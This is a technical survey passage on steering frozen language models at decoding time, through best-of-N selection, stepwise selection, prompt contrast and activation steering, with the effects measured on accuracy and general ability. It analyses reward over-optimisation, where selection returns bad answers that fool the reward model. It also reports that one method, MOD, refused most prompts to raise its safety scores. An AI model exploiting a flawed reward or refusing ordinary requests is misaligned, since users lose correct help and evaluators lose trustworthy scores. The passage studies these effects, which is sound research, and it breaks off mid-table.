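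Best-of-N can make a model less accurate for users, even though the frozen model writes every answer without steering. This is the strongest sense in which decoding-time methods preserve general ability, but it applies only to each answer taken alone, and users see only the answers the reward model selects. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem correctly 80% of the time, and the reward model scores its wrong solutions above its correct ones, perhaps because they are shorter and sound more confident. With N = 7, the user gets a correct solution only if all seven drafts are correct, which happens 21% of the time.

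### How far selection moves the model

If no two answers have the same score, best-of-N returns answer y with probability

π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Here F(y) is the probability that a single draft scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. In the earlier warfarin example, the reference model gave answers A, C and E probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and at equal weights they scored 6.5, 7.5 and 5.5. With N = 7, C wins if any of the seven drafts is C, so its probability rises to 1 − 0.8⁷ = 0.79. A's probability falls to 0.21, and E wins only if all seven drafts are E, about once in 78,000 prompts. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.87 nats.

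For any model and any reward, this divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.09 nats for N = 7. The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by score. Let u be the probability that a random draft scores lower than a given answer. For a single draft, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, while for the best of N it has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)), which is log N + (N − 1)·E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/N.

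This calculation assumes that the model almost never writes the same answer twice. Many papers treated the formula as exact in every case until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In the warfarin example, the divergence can never exceed −log 0.2 = 1.61 nats, because selection can at most return C every time. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the chosen answer beats a fresh draft from the same model, on the reward used for selection, at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because the fresh draft is as likely as any of the others to be the best of all N + 1.

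| N | Largest divergence (nats) | Highest win rate against one draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 7 | 1.09 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Most of the gain therefore comes at small N, where the drift is also small. Beirami and colleagues cite earlier studies in which best-of-N achieved a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than reinforcement learning.

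They also take a small divergence to mean that the model's capabilities are largely intact. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular ability survives. In the mathematics example, accuracy falls from 80% to 21% at a divergence of only about 0.8 nats. The direction in which divergence is measured also matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another route, and also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π_N), by N − 1 − log N. This bound is 4.05 nats for N = 7 and 94.4 for N = 100. The reverse divergence is large when answers that used to be common almost disappear, so it can reveal a loss of variety that has little effect on the usual divergence.

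### Choosing again at every step

Software can also choose among candidates several times within one answer. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes a blockwise method in which the model writes several candidates for the next block of text, a scorer picks one, and the model continues from there. Son and colleagues' method, RMOD, also works this way. If each block were a whole answer, RMOD would be a worst-case version of best-of-N.

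The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so choosing among seven candidates at each of 20 steps allows up to 20 × 1.09, or about 22 nats. Best-of-7 on whole answers can make an answer at most seven times as likely, since the answer has to be among the seven drafts. Choosing at each of 20 steps raises that limit to 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion times. The complete answer may then be one the model would practically never have written, even though it could have written each step. The actual drift will be smaller if the candidates at each step are similar.

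The extra drift also makes stepwise selection more powerful. Suppose an answer has 20 steps, and each is good half the time. The best of seven whole answers has about 13 good steps on average. Choosing the best of seven candidates at every step gives 19.8 while generating the same amount of text. Best-of-N on whole answers would need about 8 billion drafts to be allowed as much drift as those 20 steps. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simple model of this kind, where the reward of a text is the sum of the rewards of its parts, and finds that selecting whole blocks becomes inefficient as they get longer.

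### Why more drafts can make answers worse

Best-of-N can only select a good answer if the model writes one among its N drafts. If one draft in a hundred is good, seven drafts will include a good one only about 7% of the time. Fine-tuning, unlike best-of-N, could change the model so that it usually writes good answers.

Writing more drafts is the obvious remedy, but it also produces more answers that fool the reward model. Reward models tend to be most accurate on typical answers, and a large set of drafts is more likely to include rare ones. Suppose one draft in a thousand is a bad answer that the reward model rates above everything else, one in a hundred is good, and the rest are mediocre.

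| N | Returns a good answer | Returns the overrated bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 57% | 10% |
| 240 | 72% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 8,192 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

The reward model's score keeps rising with N, but true quality peaks at about 240 drafts. This is reward over-optimisation, and it happens even though the model's weights and logits are unchanged. The best N depends on how rare the two kinds of answer are, which varies by prompt and which the developer doesn't know.

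### Two verdicts on best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much quality this costs. They compare the selected answers with those of some better model π*, and their result depends on two quantities:

ε² = E_y∼π_ref [(r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))²]

C = E_y∼π* [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The first, ε², is the reward model's mean squared error, where r̂ is its score and r* the true quality. The second, coverage (C), measures how rarely the frozen model writes the answers that π* gives. If π* always gives one answer, and the frozen model gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there are cases where average quality falls short of π*'s by at least a quarter of √(C·ε²). More computing power doesn't help, because the information about which answers are good is missing.

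For best-of-N, apart from constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most

C/N + √(N·ε²)

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the drafts are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows, because the reward model's errors have more chances to decide which draft is chosen. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), while the ideal is of order ε. If ε is 0.001, these are roughly 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-N does reach the ideal rate under a stricter condition, that π* makes no answer more than C times as likely as the frozen model does, for some fixed C, provided N is chosen to suit C.

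Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the distribution

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its reward. This method uses a straight line instead, so a very high score has less effect. With β = 1, the warfarin answers A, C and E get 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The method estimates λ from N drafts, then goes through drafts and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. The multiplier has a ceiling that depends on β and not on N, so extra drafts can't push quality below a guaranteed level.

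Huang and colleagues tested both methods on right-or-wrong questions with N = 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, with four reward models. The MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry, and the MATH problems are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | GSM8K: pessimistic | MMLU: best-of-N | MMLU: pessimistic | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: pessimistic |
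|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N made the frozen model worse at school mathematics, which is direct evidence that selection alone can lower general ability. With the two largest reward models, it improved accuracy on all three tests. The reward model mattered far more than the method. Many of the differences between the methods are within the margin of error. The comparison is also biased towards the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues picked its best β but did not pick the best N for best-of-N.

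Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different conclusion by measuring success differently. They argue that squared error is the wrong measure of a reward model for this purpose, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which draft wins. People also usually say which of two answers they prefer rather than assign each a true numerical quality. Sriraman and Block therefore measure how often the reward model misorders two random drafts, and they judge a method by its win rate against the frozen model. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic method can do much worse.

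The theorems don't contradict each other. Best-of-N does badly on average quality when rare answers have very high rewards. If 1% of answers are worth 100 points instead of 1, the average rises by about a point, but those answers can change the win rate by only about one percentage point. Which measure is better depends on the objective. Win rate suits helpfulness, where one answer is usually only slightly better than another. A good win rate is less reassuring for harmlessness, since a dangerous dose in one answer out of a thousand hardly affects it but could seriously harm the patient who gets that answer. For questions with only right and wrong answers, the two measures agree, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

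Both also find that a large N leads to over-optimisation. Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than the pessimistic method. The model writes N drafts, and the software keeps the top N/M by score and returns one of those at random. With 1,000 drafts and M = 10, it picks from the 100 highest-scoring. However large N gets, no answer becomes more than about M times as likely as it was without selection. In the invented example with one overrated answer in a thousand, M = 91 and a very large N would return a good answer 91% of the time, which is better than best-of-N at its peak. Over-optimisation returns if M is too high, so the developer still has to tune M.

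### Scoring the steps

Stepwise selection needs a scorer that can judge unfinished work. A process reward model does this by scoring each step of an answer. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, train such models in several ways, depending on the task. For mathematics, they have a model finish the solution several times from each step and check the final answers. The target for step t is the average of

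r_t + γ^(n−t) · z

where r_t scores the step itself, z is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, n is the number of steps, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. For how engaging a solution is, a language model judges the completions instead. For general questions, which have no clear steps, they fall back on a reward model trained on whole answers, with the weakness already described for half-finished text.

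During generation, the frozen model proposes several versions of the next step and the software keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows results for an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on MATH problems and in simulated programming tutorials. Each run used a single scorer, so these experiments don't test a weighted mix.

| Scorer used | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: engagement | Tutoring: accuracy | Tutoring: engagement |
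|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 51.3 | 64.0 | 33.8 |
| Accuracy | 76.3 | 47.2 | 71.3 | 26.6 |
| Engagement | 70.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 46.6 |

Each scorer raised its own objective. Shen and colleagues report that the other objectives stayed close to their starting levels. This was true of accuracy when engagement was the target, which is useful evidence that ability was preserved, because a program can check mathematical answers and the engagement scorer didn't measure correctness. But guidance for accuracy lowered engagement in tutoring by 7.2 points, about a fifth of its starting level.

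On human values, a Llama model improved in helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness no matter which of the three scorers guided it. The honesty scorer raised truthfulness from 19.0 to 33.8, slightly more than the truthfulness scorer did (33.0), so the three scorers probably measure much the same thing. Some of the gain may be over-optimisation, because trained reward models both guided and graded the answers.

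Shen and colleagues also compared selection with fine-tuning. In mathematics, their multi-objective version of DPO raised accuracy by at most 2.5 points, while selection using the scorer trained on the formula above raised it by 11.4 points, to 79.9. For engagement, fine-tuning scored 88.4 and selection scored 71.9. They conclude that selection works best where a program can verify the result, and that fine-tuning suits more subjective objectives.

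### Mismatched scales and Swiss-Knife

Choosing by weighted sum also requires scores on comparable scales, because multiplying every harmlessness score by ten can change which candidate has the highest sum. An objective's influence on the ranking is proportional to its preference weight times the standard deviation of its scores across the candidates.

In *Swiss-Knife*, a September 2026 paper on selection with several objectives, the typical standard deviations of the scores were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, the three objectives would have had 52.2%, 39.0% and 8.9% of the influence instead of a third each. Suppose one candidate is two standard deviations more honest than another but half a standard deviation less harmless. Its honesty score is 0.0016 higher and its harmlessness score is 0.0025 lower, so the plain sum favours the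 other candidate.

The method corrects for this and then compares the candidates in pairs:

1. A small drafting model writes seven candidates for the next step.
2. Three scorers, one per objective, score each candidate. A scorer is a copy of a frozen 7B model with a small add-on trained by DPO, and the score is the average difference per token between the log-probabilities with and without the add-on.
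3. For each objective, the software subtracts the mean of the seven scores and divides by their standard deviation. It then adds up the results using the preference weights.
4. The candidates play five rounds of a tournament. The result of each match depends half on these combined scores and half on how probable the drafting model finds each candidate. Uncertain scores count for less.
5. The software draws the winner at random, favouring candidates with high ratings and high scores, and the drafting model continues from there.

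Rescaling within the batch can amplify noise. If all seven candidates are equally harmless, their harmlessness scores differ only by noise, but dividing by the standard deviation gives those differences as much weight as real ones.

The case for the tournament is also weaker than the case for rescaling. *Swiss-Knife* proves that a small error in the scores can completely change which candidate scores highest but has only a limited effect on the tournament's outcome. However, this stability comes largely from drawing the winner at random, and a random draw based on the plain scores would also be stable. In another test, shuffling the uncertainty estimates among the candidates did not worsen the results, so the estimates held little information about which scores were wrong.

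The comparison used 120 prompts and seven settings of the preference weights. A 32B Qwen model judged the answers. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, so it is low if any of them is low. The alternatives included ARGS, which scores half-finished text; MOD, which mixes the predictions of specialised models; and Rewarded Soups, which averages those models' weights.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Combined | Combined at equal weights |
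|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| Unsteered 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.753 |
| Best-of-N (N = 7) | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.753 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 0.763 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 0.446 |

Swiss-Knife was the only method with a higher overall score than the unsteered model. MOD's high safety score came from refusing 66.6% of prompts, compared with 29.9% for the unsteered model and 27.5% for Swiss-Knife. Best-of-N scored only 0.008 below the unsteered model, whose score varied by 0.030 between settings even though it does not use the weights.

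The overall score is a harmonic mean, which is unfair to methods that follow the weights. With all the weight on harmlessness, Rewarded Soups reached 0.998 for safety and fell to 0.408 for quality. This is largely what should happen with those weights, but the harmonic mean penalised it heavily. At equal weights, Rewarded Soups beat the unsteered model.

Swiss-Knife barely followed the weights. Its combined score varied by 0.028 across the weightings, no more than the unsteered model's, and its honesty score was lowest (0.649) when all the weight was on honesty. The random draw helps explain this, because at the published settings a candidate one standard deviation above average in both rating and score is only about twice as likely to be chosen as one that far below average in both.

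With selection this gentle, much of the improvement may come from the drafting model. That model is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while the unsteered model in the table is a 7B one, and the comparison doesn't include the 3B model's answers without selection. The claim that every answer is one the frozen model could have written therefore applies to the 3B model. Knowledge that only the 7B model has can affect which candidate is chosen, but it can't add anything to the candidates.

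Turning off the rescaling lowered the combined score from 0.741 to 0.524, averaged prompt by prompt on half of the prompts. Quality and honesty fell sharply while safety hardly changed, as expected from the unequal influence. But the change also removed the rescaling from the final draw, so the tournament ratings outweighed the scores there by a factor of about 500. We therefore can't tell from this test how much of the drop came from neglecting honesty.

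The drafting model, the scorers and the judge all belong to the Qwen family, and a judge may favour text from related models. The judge's helpfulness ratings were also unstable. When it separately graded two runs with identical settings, the correlation was only 0.27.

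## Steering with prompts and internal activations

Most methods that steer a frozen model token by token rely on a specialised model, reward model or value function trained for each objective. A prompt can steer the model without this extra training. For example, a prompt requesting caution about medicines shifts an instruction-tuned model's predictions towards cautious answers, and software can measure and amplify that shift at each token. Software can also edit the model's internal activations as it processes and generates text.

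### Contrasting two prompts

Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, give the model two prompts for each objective, one that promotes it and one that works against it. Their method, MCA, finds the prompts as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, and a reward model scores them.
2. The model sees the better half as examples and writes more answers like them, then does the same with the worse half. This repeats until the best and worst answers stop changing.
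3. A stronger language model reads the best and worst answers and writes an instruction that would encourage each kind.

Generation itself doesn't use the reward model. For one objective, MCA subtracts the logits under the opposing prompt z⁻ from those under the promoting prompt z⁺, which gives

p(v) ∝ π(v|z⁺) / π(v|z⁻)

For several objectives, the natural extension is to add up the weighted differences in logits. The published formula instead averages the ratios:

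p(v) ∝ Σ_i w_i · π(v|z_i⁺) / π(v|z_i⁻)

The two versions differ when objectives conflict. Suppose a word's ratio is 4 for helpfulness and 1/4 for harmlessness. With equal weights, the differences in logits cancel, but the average ratio is 2.125, so MCA favours the word. A low value for harmlessness can't rule the word out, whereas it could when MOD mixes logits from different models.

Neither version includes the model's ordinary prediction, so both can lose some of the model's knowledge. In the earlier example, suppose the model gives "bleeding" a probability of 0.8 and "drowsiness" 0.2 under every prompt. Both ratios are 1, so MCA gives each word 50%. MCA discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one under the promoting prompt, but it keeps "drowsiness", which is a quarter as likely as "bleeding".

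Fu and colleagues tested MCA on the small model Phi-2 and on Llama 2 7B. With one objective at a time, the pretrained Llama model's helpfulness reward rose from 0.47 to 1.03 and its harmlessness reward from −0.17 to −0.03. On a second dataset, helpfulness rose but harmlessness did not. With two objectives, varying the weights gave each model a range of trade-offs between helpfulness and either harmlessness or humour, instead of a single result. With three objectives, all three of Phi-2's rewards rose at once. The paper plots the multi-objective results but does not give the numbers.

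When Fu and colleagues dropped the opposing prompts and averaged the predictions under the promoting ones, the resulting front lay entirely inside MCA's. MCA's advantage may come partly from stronger steering, because an average can't favour a word more than the most favourable prompt does, while subtracting the predictions under an opposing prompt exaggerates the difference between the two prompts. Reward models also helped to build the prompts and graded the answers. Fu and colleagues suggest that avoiding fine-tuning avoids forgetting, but they didn't test knowledge or mathematics.

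Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, use a formula that keeps the model's own prediction:

log p(v) = log π(v|instruction) + k·a · [log π(v|instruction) − log π(v)] + constant

In the formula, k sets the overall strength, and a is larger when an outside model gives the first draft a low score. If an instruction doesn't affect "bleeding" and "drowsiness", their probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Across eight open models, the steered model won more often than it lost against the unsteered model, by 64.4 percentage points for helpfulness, 30 for honesty and 10.6 for harmlessness. Xia and Deng excluded garbled answers from this comparison. The unsteered model received no alignment instruction, so these figures don't measure how much the formula adds to an ordinary prompt.

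### Recovering rewards from the model itself

A specialised model reveals its own reward through the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, replace the specialised model with the frozen model itself, prompted with a written preference c_k such as "use concise language":

r_k(v) = β log [π(v|c_k) / π(v)]

MATO then generates each token in four steps:

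1. For each preference, add up the rewards of the tokens written so far to get R_k.
2. Shift weight towards neglected preferences, setting w_k ∝ w_k⁰ · exp(−R_k/τ), where w_k⁰ is the user's weight and τ limits the change.
3. Combine the predictions as π′(v) ∝ π(v|all preferences) · Π_k π(v|c_k)^w_k.
4. Make 80 small updates that move the prediction further from the unprompted one while keeping it near π′, then sample a token.

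If the user weights expertise and accessibility equally, and the rewards so far are 1 for expertise and 0 for accessibility, then with τ = 1 the weights become 0.27 for expertise and 0.73 for accessibility. This assumes that a point of one reward is worth a point of the other, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation does not establish this. The rewards ranked the objectives in the same order as outside language models did 66% to 72% of the time.

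The exponents in step 3 add up to two, so MATO sharpens predictions even where no preference applies. If every prompt gives "bleeding" a probability of 0.8 and "drowsiness" 0.2, step 3 raises "bleeding" to 0.94, and at the published settings step 4 raises it to about 0.98. The most likely word stays the same, so a multiple-choice score might not change. But the model's confidence would rise just as much when its first choice is wrong, and its answers would vary less.

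Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 requests, each with four preferences covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference and on how well they met the original request. OPAD, an earlier method, amplifies the effect of a single combined prompt.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: average preference | worst preference | original request | Llama 3.1 8B: average preference | worst preference | original request |
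|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences given | 3.66 | 2.34 | 4.30 | 3.36 | 2.04 | 4.08 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 4.19 | 3.23 | 4.28 | 3.97 | 2.96 | 4.06 |
| OPAD | 4.28 | 3.39 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 3.10 | 3.58 |
| MATO | 4.30 | 3.42 | 4.33 | 4.08 | 3.22 | 4.11 |

An ordinary prompt achieved more than 80% of MATO's gain in the average preference score on both models. MATO's clearest advantage over the prompt was on the worst-served preference, which it is designed to improve. OPAD lowered Llama's helpfulness score on the original request by half a point, even though the weights were frozen. MATO avoided that loss, but the helpfulness score doesn't measure knowledge or mathematical ability.

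MATO outscored the prompt by a wider margin with six preferences (3.88 against 3.51) than with two (4.33 against 4.31). When Luo and colleagues varied the weights on helpfulness and humour, MATO also achieved better trade-offs between the two than the other methods that need no training.

### Adding vectors to the hidden states

Inside a language model, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). Activation steering adds a vector v to this state at a chosen layer:

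h′ = h + αv

The simplest way to find the steering vector v is to run the model on texts that show a quality and texts that lack it, then subtract the average hidden state for the second group from the average for the first. The strength α is adjustable. Adding a vector for helpfulness and another for harmlessness can fail, because one may cancel or overwhelm the other.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, train a vector θ_t for each attribute, together with a gate that decides how much of it each token needs. Their method, MAT-STEER, computes

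h′ = h + Σ_t σ(u_t·h + b_t) · θ_t

and then rescales h′ to the length of h. The gate σ(u_t·h + b_t) lies between 0 and 1. In a question about how immigration has "harmed" the job market, the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly shut at "the".

Training moves the hidden states of undesirable answers towards those of desirable ones. It also penalises gates that open on desirable states, gates that open too often on undesirable ones, and vectors that aren't perpendicular to each other. For three attributes, the method trains about 25,000 parameters while the model's own weights stay frozen. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias, where higher is better.

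| Method | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.32 | 51.26 | 56.46 |
| DPO with LoRA | 56.10 | 55.94 | 57.51 |
| LITO (earlier steering method) | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 |
| MAT-STEER | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

MAT-STEER led on all three. Trained on a tenth of the data, it scored 60.05 on TruthfulQA, higher than DPO trained on all of it. In a separate test, GPT-4 graded written answers on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and MAT-STEER beat DPO 62.9% of the time and LITO 55.8%.

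In MAT-STEER, using gates sparingly seems to matter more than keeping the vectors perpendicular. Training only to move the hidden states gave a score of 53.82 on TruthfulQA. Adding the perpendicularity penalty raised this to 54.37, and adding the penalty on frequently open gates instead raised it to 56.73. A comparison between gating and steering every token is hard to interpret because the starting scores come from a Qwen model and the MAT-STEER results come from Llama.

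Nguyen and colleagues say that MAT-STEER doesn't degrade the model's original capabilities, but their evidence is weak. One test measures whether free answers to TruthfulQA questions are worded more like correct references than incorrect ones. MAT-STEER scored 45.97 and supervised fine-tuning 43.83. The other test, FaithEval, uses questions about passages that contradict common sense. MAT-STEER scored 56.89 and DPO 51.20, but the paper's examples are inconsistent about whether the correct answer should follow the false passage or reject it. Neither comparison includes the unsteered model, so neither shows whether steering reduced the model's capabilities.

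### Side effects on knowledge and reasoning

Leaving the weights unchanged does little to protect a model's general ability when its activations are steered. Adding the same vector to every token's activations at one layer is equivalent to adding a bias to that layer's output. A developer could save that bias as a model parameter and call the result fine-tuning. Every later layer then computes from the altered activations, and later tokens use them too.

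In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affects performance using Auto Steer, a commercial tool that takes a description such as "be empathetic" and selects which internal features to change. They had two instruction-tuned Llama models answer 171 MMLU questions in 14 styles, writing out their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer's coherence and how well it matched the style.

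| Method | 8B: accuracy | coherence | style | 70B: accuracy | coherence | style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style requested | 64.1 | 4.57 | 2.78 | 85.5 | 4.95 | 3.09 |
| Style requested in the prompt | 66.2 | 4.62 | 2.98 | 86.9 | 4.95 | 3.11 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3 | 2.24 | 3.34 | 73.4 | 3.89 | 3.57 |
| Both | 52.9 | 2.52 | 3.86 | 79.0 | 4.41 | 3.33 |

Auto Steer changed the style more than a prompt did, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 18 points and the larger one's by 12, while the prompt didn't reduce accuracy. Steering the 8B model to be "educational" lowered its accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of guessing, while "concise" steering left it at 60.8%. Sprejer and colleagues counted answers without the required answer tag as wrong, so some of the loss may reflect garbled output rather than missing knowledge.

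Other experiments found much less damage. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA typically changed by less than 5% across several models, behaviours and steering strengths. Differences in strength probably explain part of the disagreement. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that text stayed largely fluent at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 and deteriorated at 0.8 and above. Its vectors suppress an argument's content so that the model attends to the logical form. Factual knowledge declined sharply under this steering, while formal logic often held up better.

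The choice of which tokens to steer also affects general ability. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), an older method at its best settings made the model answer MMLU questions with fragments of web addresses when it steered every token. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared uniform steering with two methods that leave a token alone if its hidden state already lies on the honest or compassionate side of a boundary. One method reflects the remaining states across the boundary, so those close to it barely move. The other moves them to a fixed target. On Llama 3.3 70B and a 27B Qwen model, uniform steering lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of conversation the most, and the reflecting method lowered them the least. The fixed-target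 method still reduced general ability when it steered Llama towards honesty.

A separate group, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a way to estimate the damage from the edit itself:

D = (h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h)

Σ is a matrix calculated from hidden states on ordinary text, and it makes D large when the edit moves along directions the model uses heavily. For a 14B Qwen model, the correlation between D and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But the comparison covered a range of steering strengths, and stronger steering tends to both raise D and lower accuracy, so the correlation doesn't prove that D identifies the safest direction at a given strength.

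Side effects also complicate steering towards several objectives. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas steering with random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points.

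Steering can cause these side effects even when the vectors are perpendicular. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that vectors closer to perpendicular combine better, and *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends making them perpendicular, though it says that some interference remains. But in Ong and colleagues' experiments, the similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between the two vectors is the same whichever one is used, so it can't predict these opposite effects. Neither can a theory that relies only on the overlap between objectives and abilities.

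Ong and colleagues got better forecasts of side effects by estimating how an edit would spread through the later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. They correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the side effects they flagged as major.

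## Does general ability survive, and at what cost?

People who say that decoding-time methods preserve general ability may mean that the original model still exists, or that its steered answers are as good as before. The original model certainly still exists. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, steer a model by adding a vector u to its last hidden state h, just before the model turns it into logits:

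p = softmax(W(h + u) + b)

Here W and b are frozen weights, and setting u to zero restores the original model exactly. The advantage is limited, because a developer who saves a copy before fine-tuning can also restore the original. However, software can turn steering off for a single request, such as one about chemistry, without loading another model. A LoRA add-on is just as easy to turn off.

Only experiments can show whether the model keeps its general ability when steered. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that any intervention that changes an answer can harm qualities the objective doesn't measure. The useful experiments test knowledge, mathematics or programming with steering switched on, and compare the results with those of both the unsteered model and a fine-tuned one.

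### Benchmarks with steering switched on

Few papers on multi-objective decoding test whether general ability survives. Methods that steer a frozen model towards several objectives include MOD, GenARM, PARM, UniARM, RMOD, CAGE, LLMdoctor, Swiss-Knife, MCA, MATO, MAT-STEER and the stepwise selection of Shen, Xia and colleagues. For nine of these twelve, the main results come only from reward models or language-model judges. Fu and colleagues, for example, present MCA's multi-objective results as Pareto fronts of reward scores. MAT-STEER's main results come from multiple-choice tests of the qualities it targets. Only the papers on MOD and stepwise selection include mathematics tests, and the MOD paper doesn't compare its results with an untuned model's.

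Methods that use a single combined objective provide more direct evidence. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a small aligned model starts each answer and a large pretrained model finishes it. The small model, Pilot-3B, had DPO training on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which lowered its scores in mathematics and programming. It drafts up to 512 tokens, and the large model takes over at the first point in the draft where the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to six consecutive tokens reaches 0.8. The method raised Llama 3 70B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 2.2% to 20.9%, and none of the three large models tested got worse at mathematics or programming.

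The switching rule is a better explanation for why the large models kept their abilities than the one Song and colleagues give, which is that the models' parameters didn't change. On mathematics problems, the large model usually took over early and wrote most of the solution, while on AlpacaEval it took over later. The method therefore steers least on the problems where steering could most harm mathematical ability. The gains in programming are only two to five problems out of 164.

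In *Textual Self-Attention Network*, Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) compare their method, TSAN, with both an unsteered model and a fine-tuned version of it, which is rare. In TSAN, the model writes several answers and a reward model picks the best four. The model then describes their strengths and weaknesses, writes a new answer that combines the strengths, and critiques the result, for up to five rounds. They tested TSAN on a 70B Llama model that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model scored 22.0 without TSAN and 28.2 with it, while a version trained with DPO scored 25.8.

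The low scores are a reason for caution about TSAN's gain. The official instruction-tuned 70B Llama scored only 24.0, while a 7B Qwen model scored 68.5 on MATH problems in experiments by Shen, Xia and colleagues. The test may have marked many correct solutions wrong because of their format or length, so some of TSAN's gain may come from tidier answers. TSAN also lets the model attempt each problem many times, which can improve its math results regardless of which answers the reward model scores highly.

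The table compares these results with others for frozen models. TPO is an older method that repeatedly critiques and revises a single answer. The best-of-N result comes from Huang and colleagues, the two honesty results from Herbster and colleagues, and the Auto Steer results from Sprejer and colleagues.

| Frozen model | Method | Objective | Test | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
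| Llama 3 70B | Small model starts the answer | Helpful, harmless and honest | GSM8K | 82.18 | 82.18 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | Small model starts the answer | Helpful, harmless and honest | HumanEval (programming) | 54.27 | 56.10 | +1.83 |
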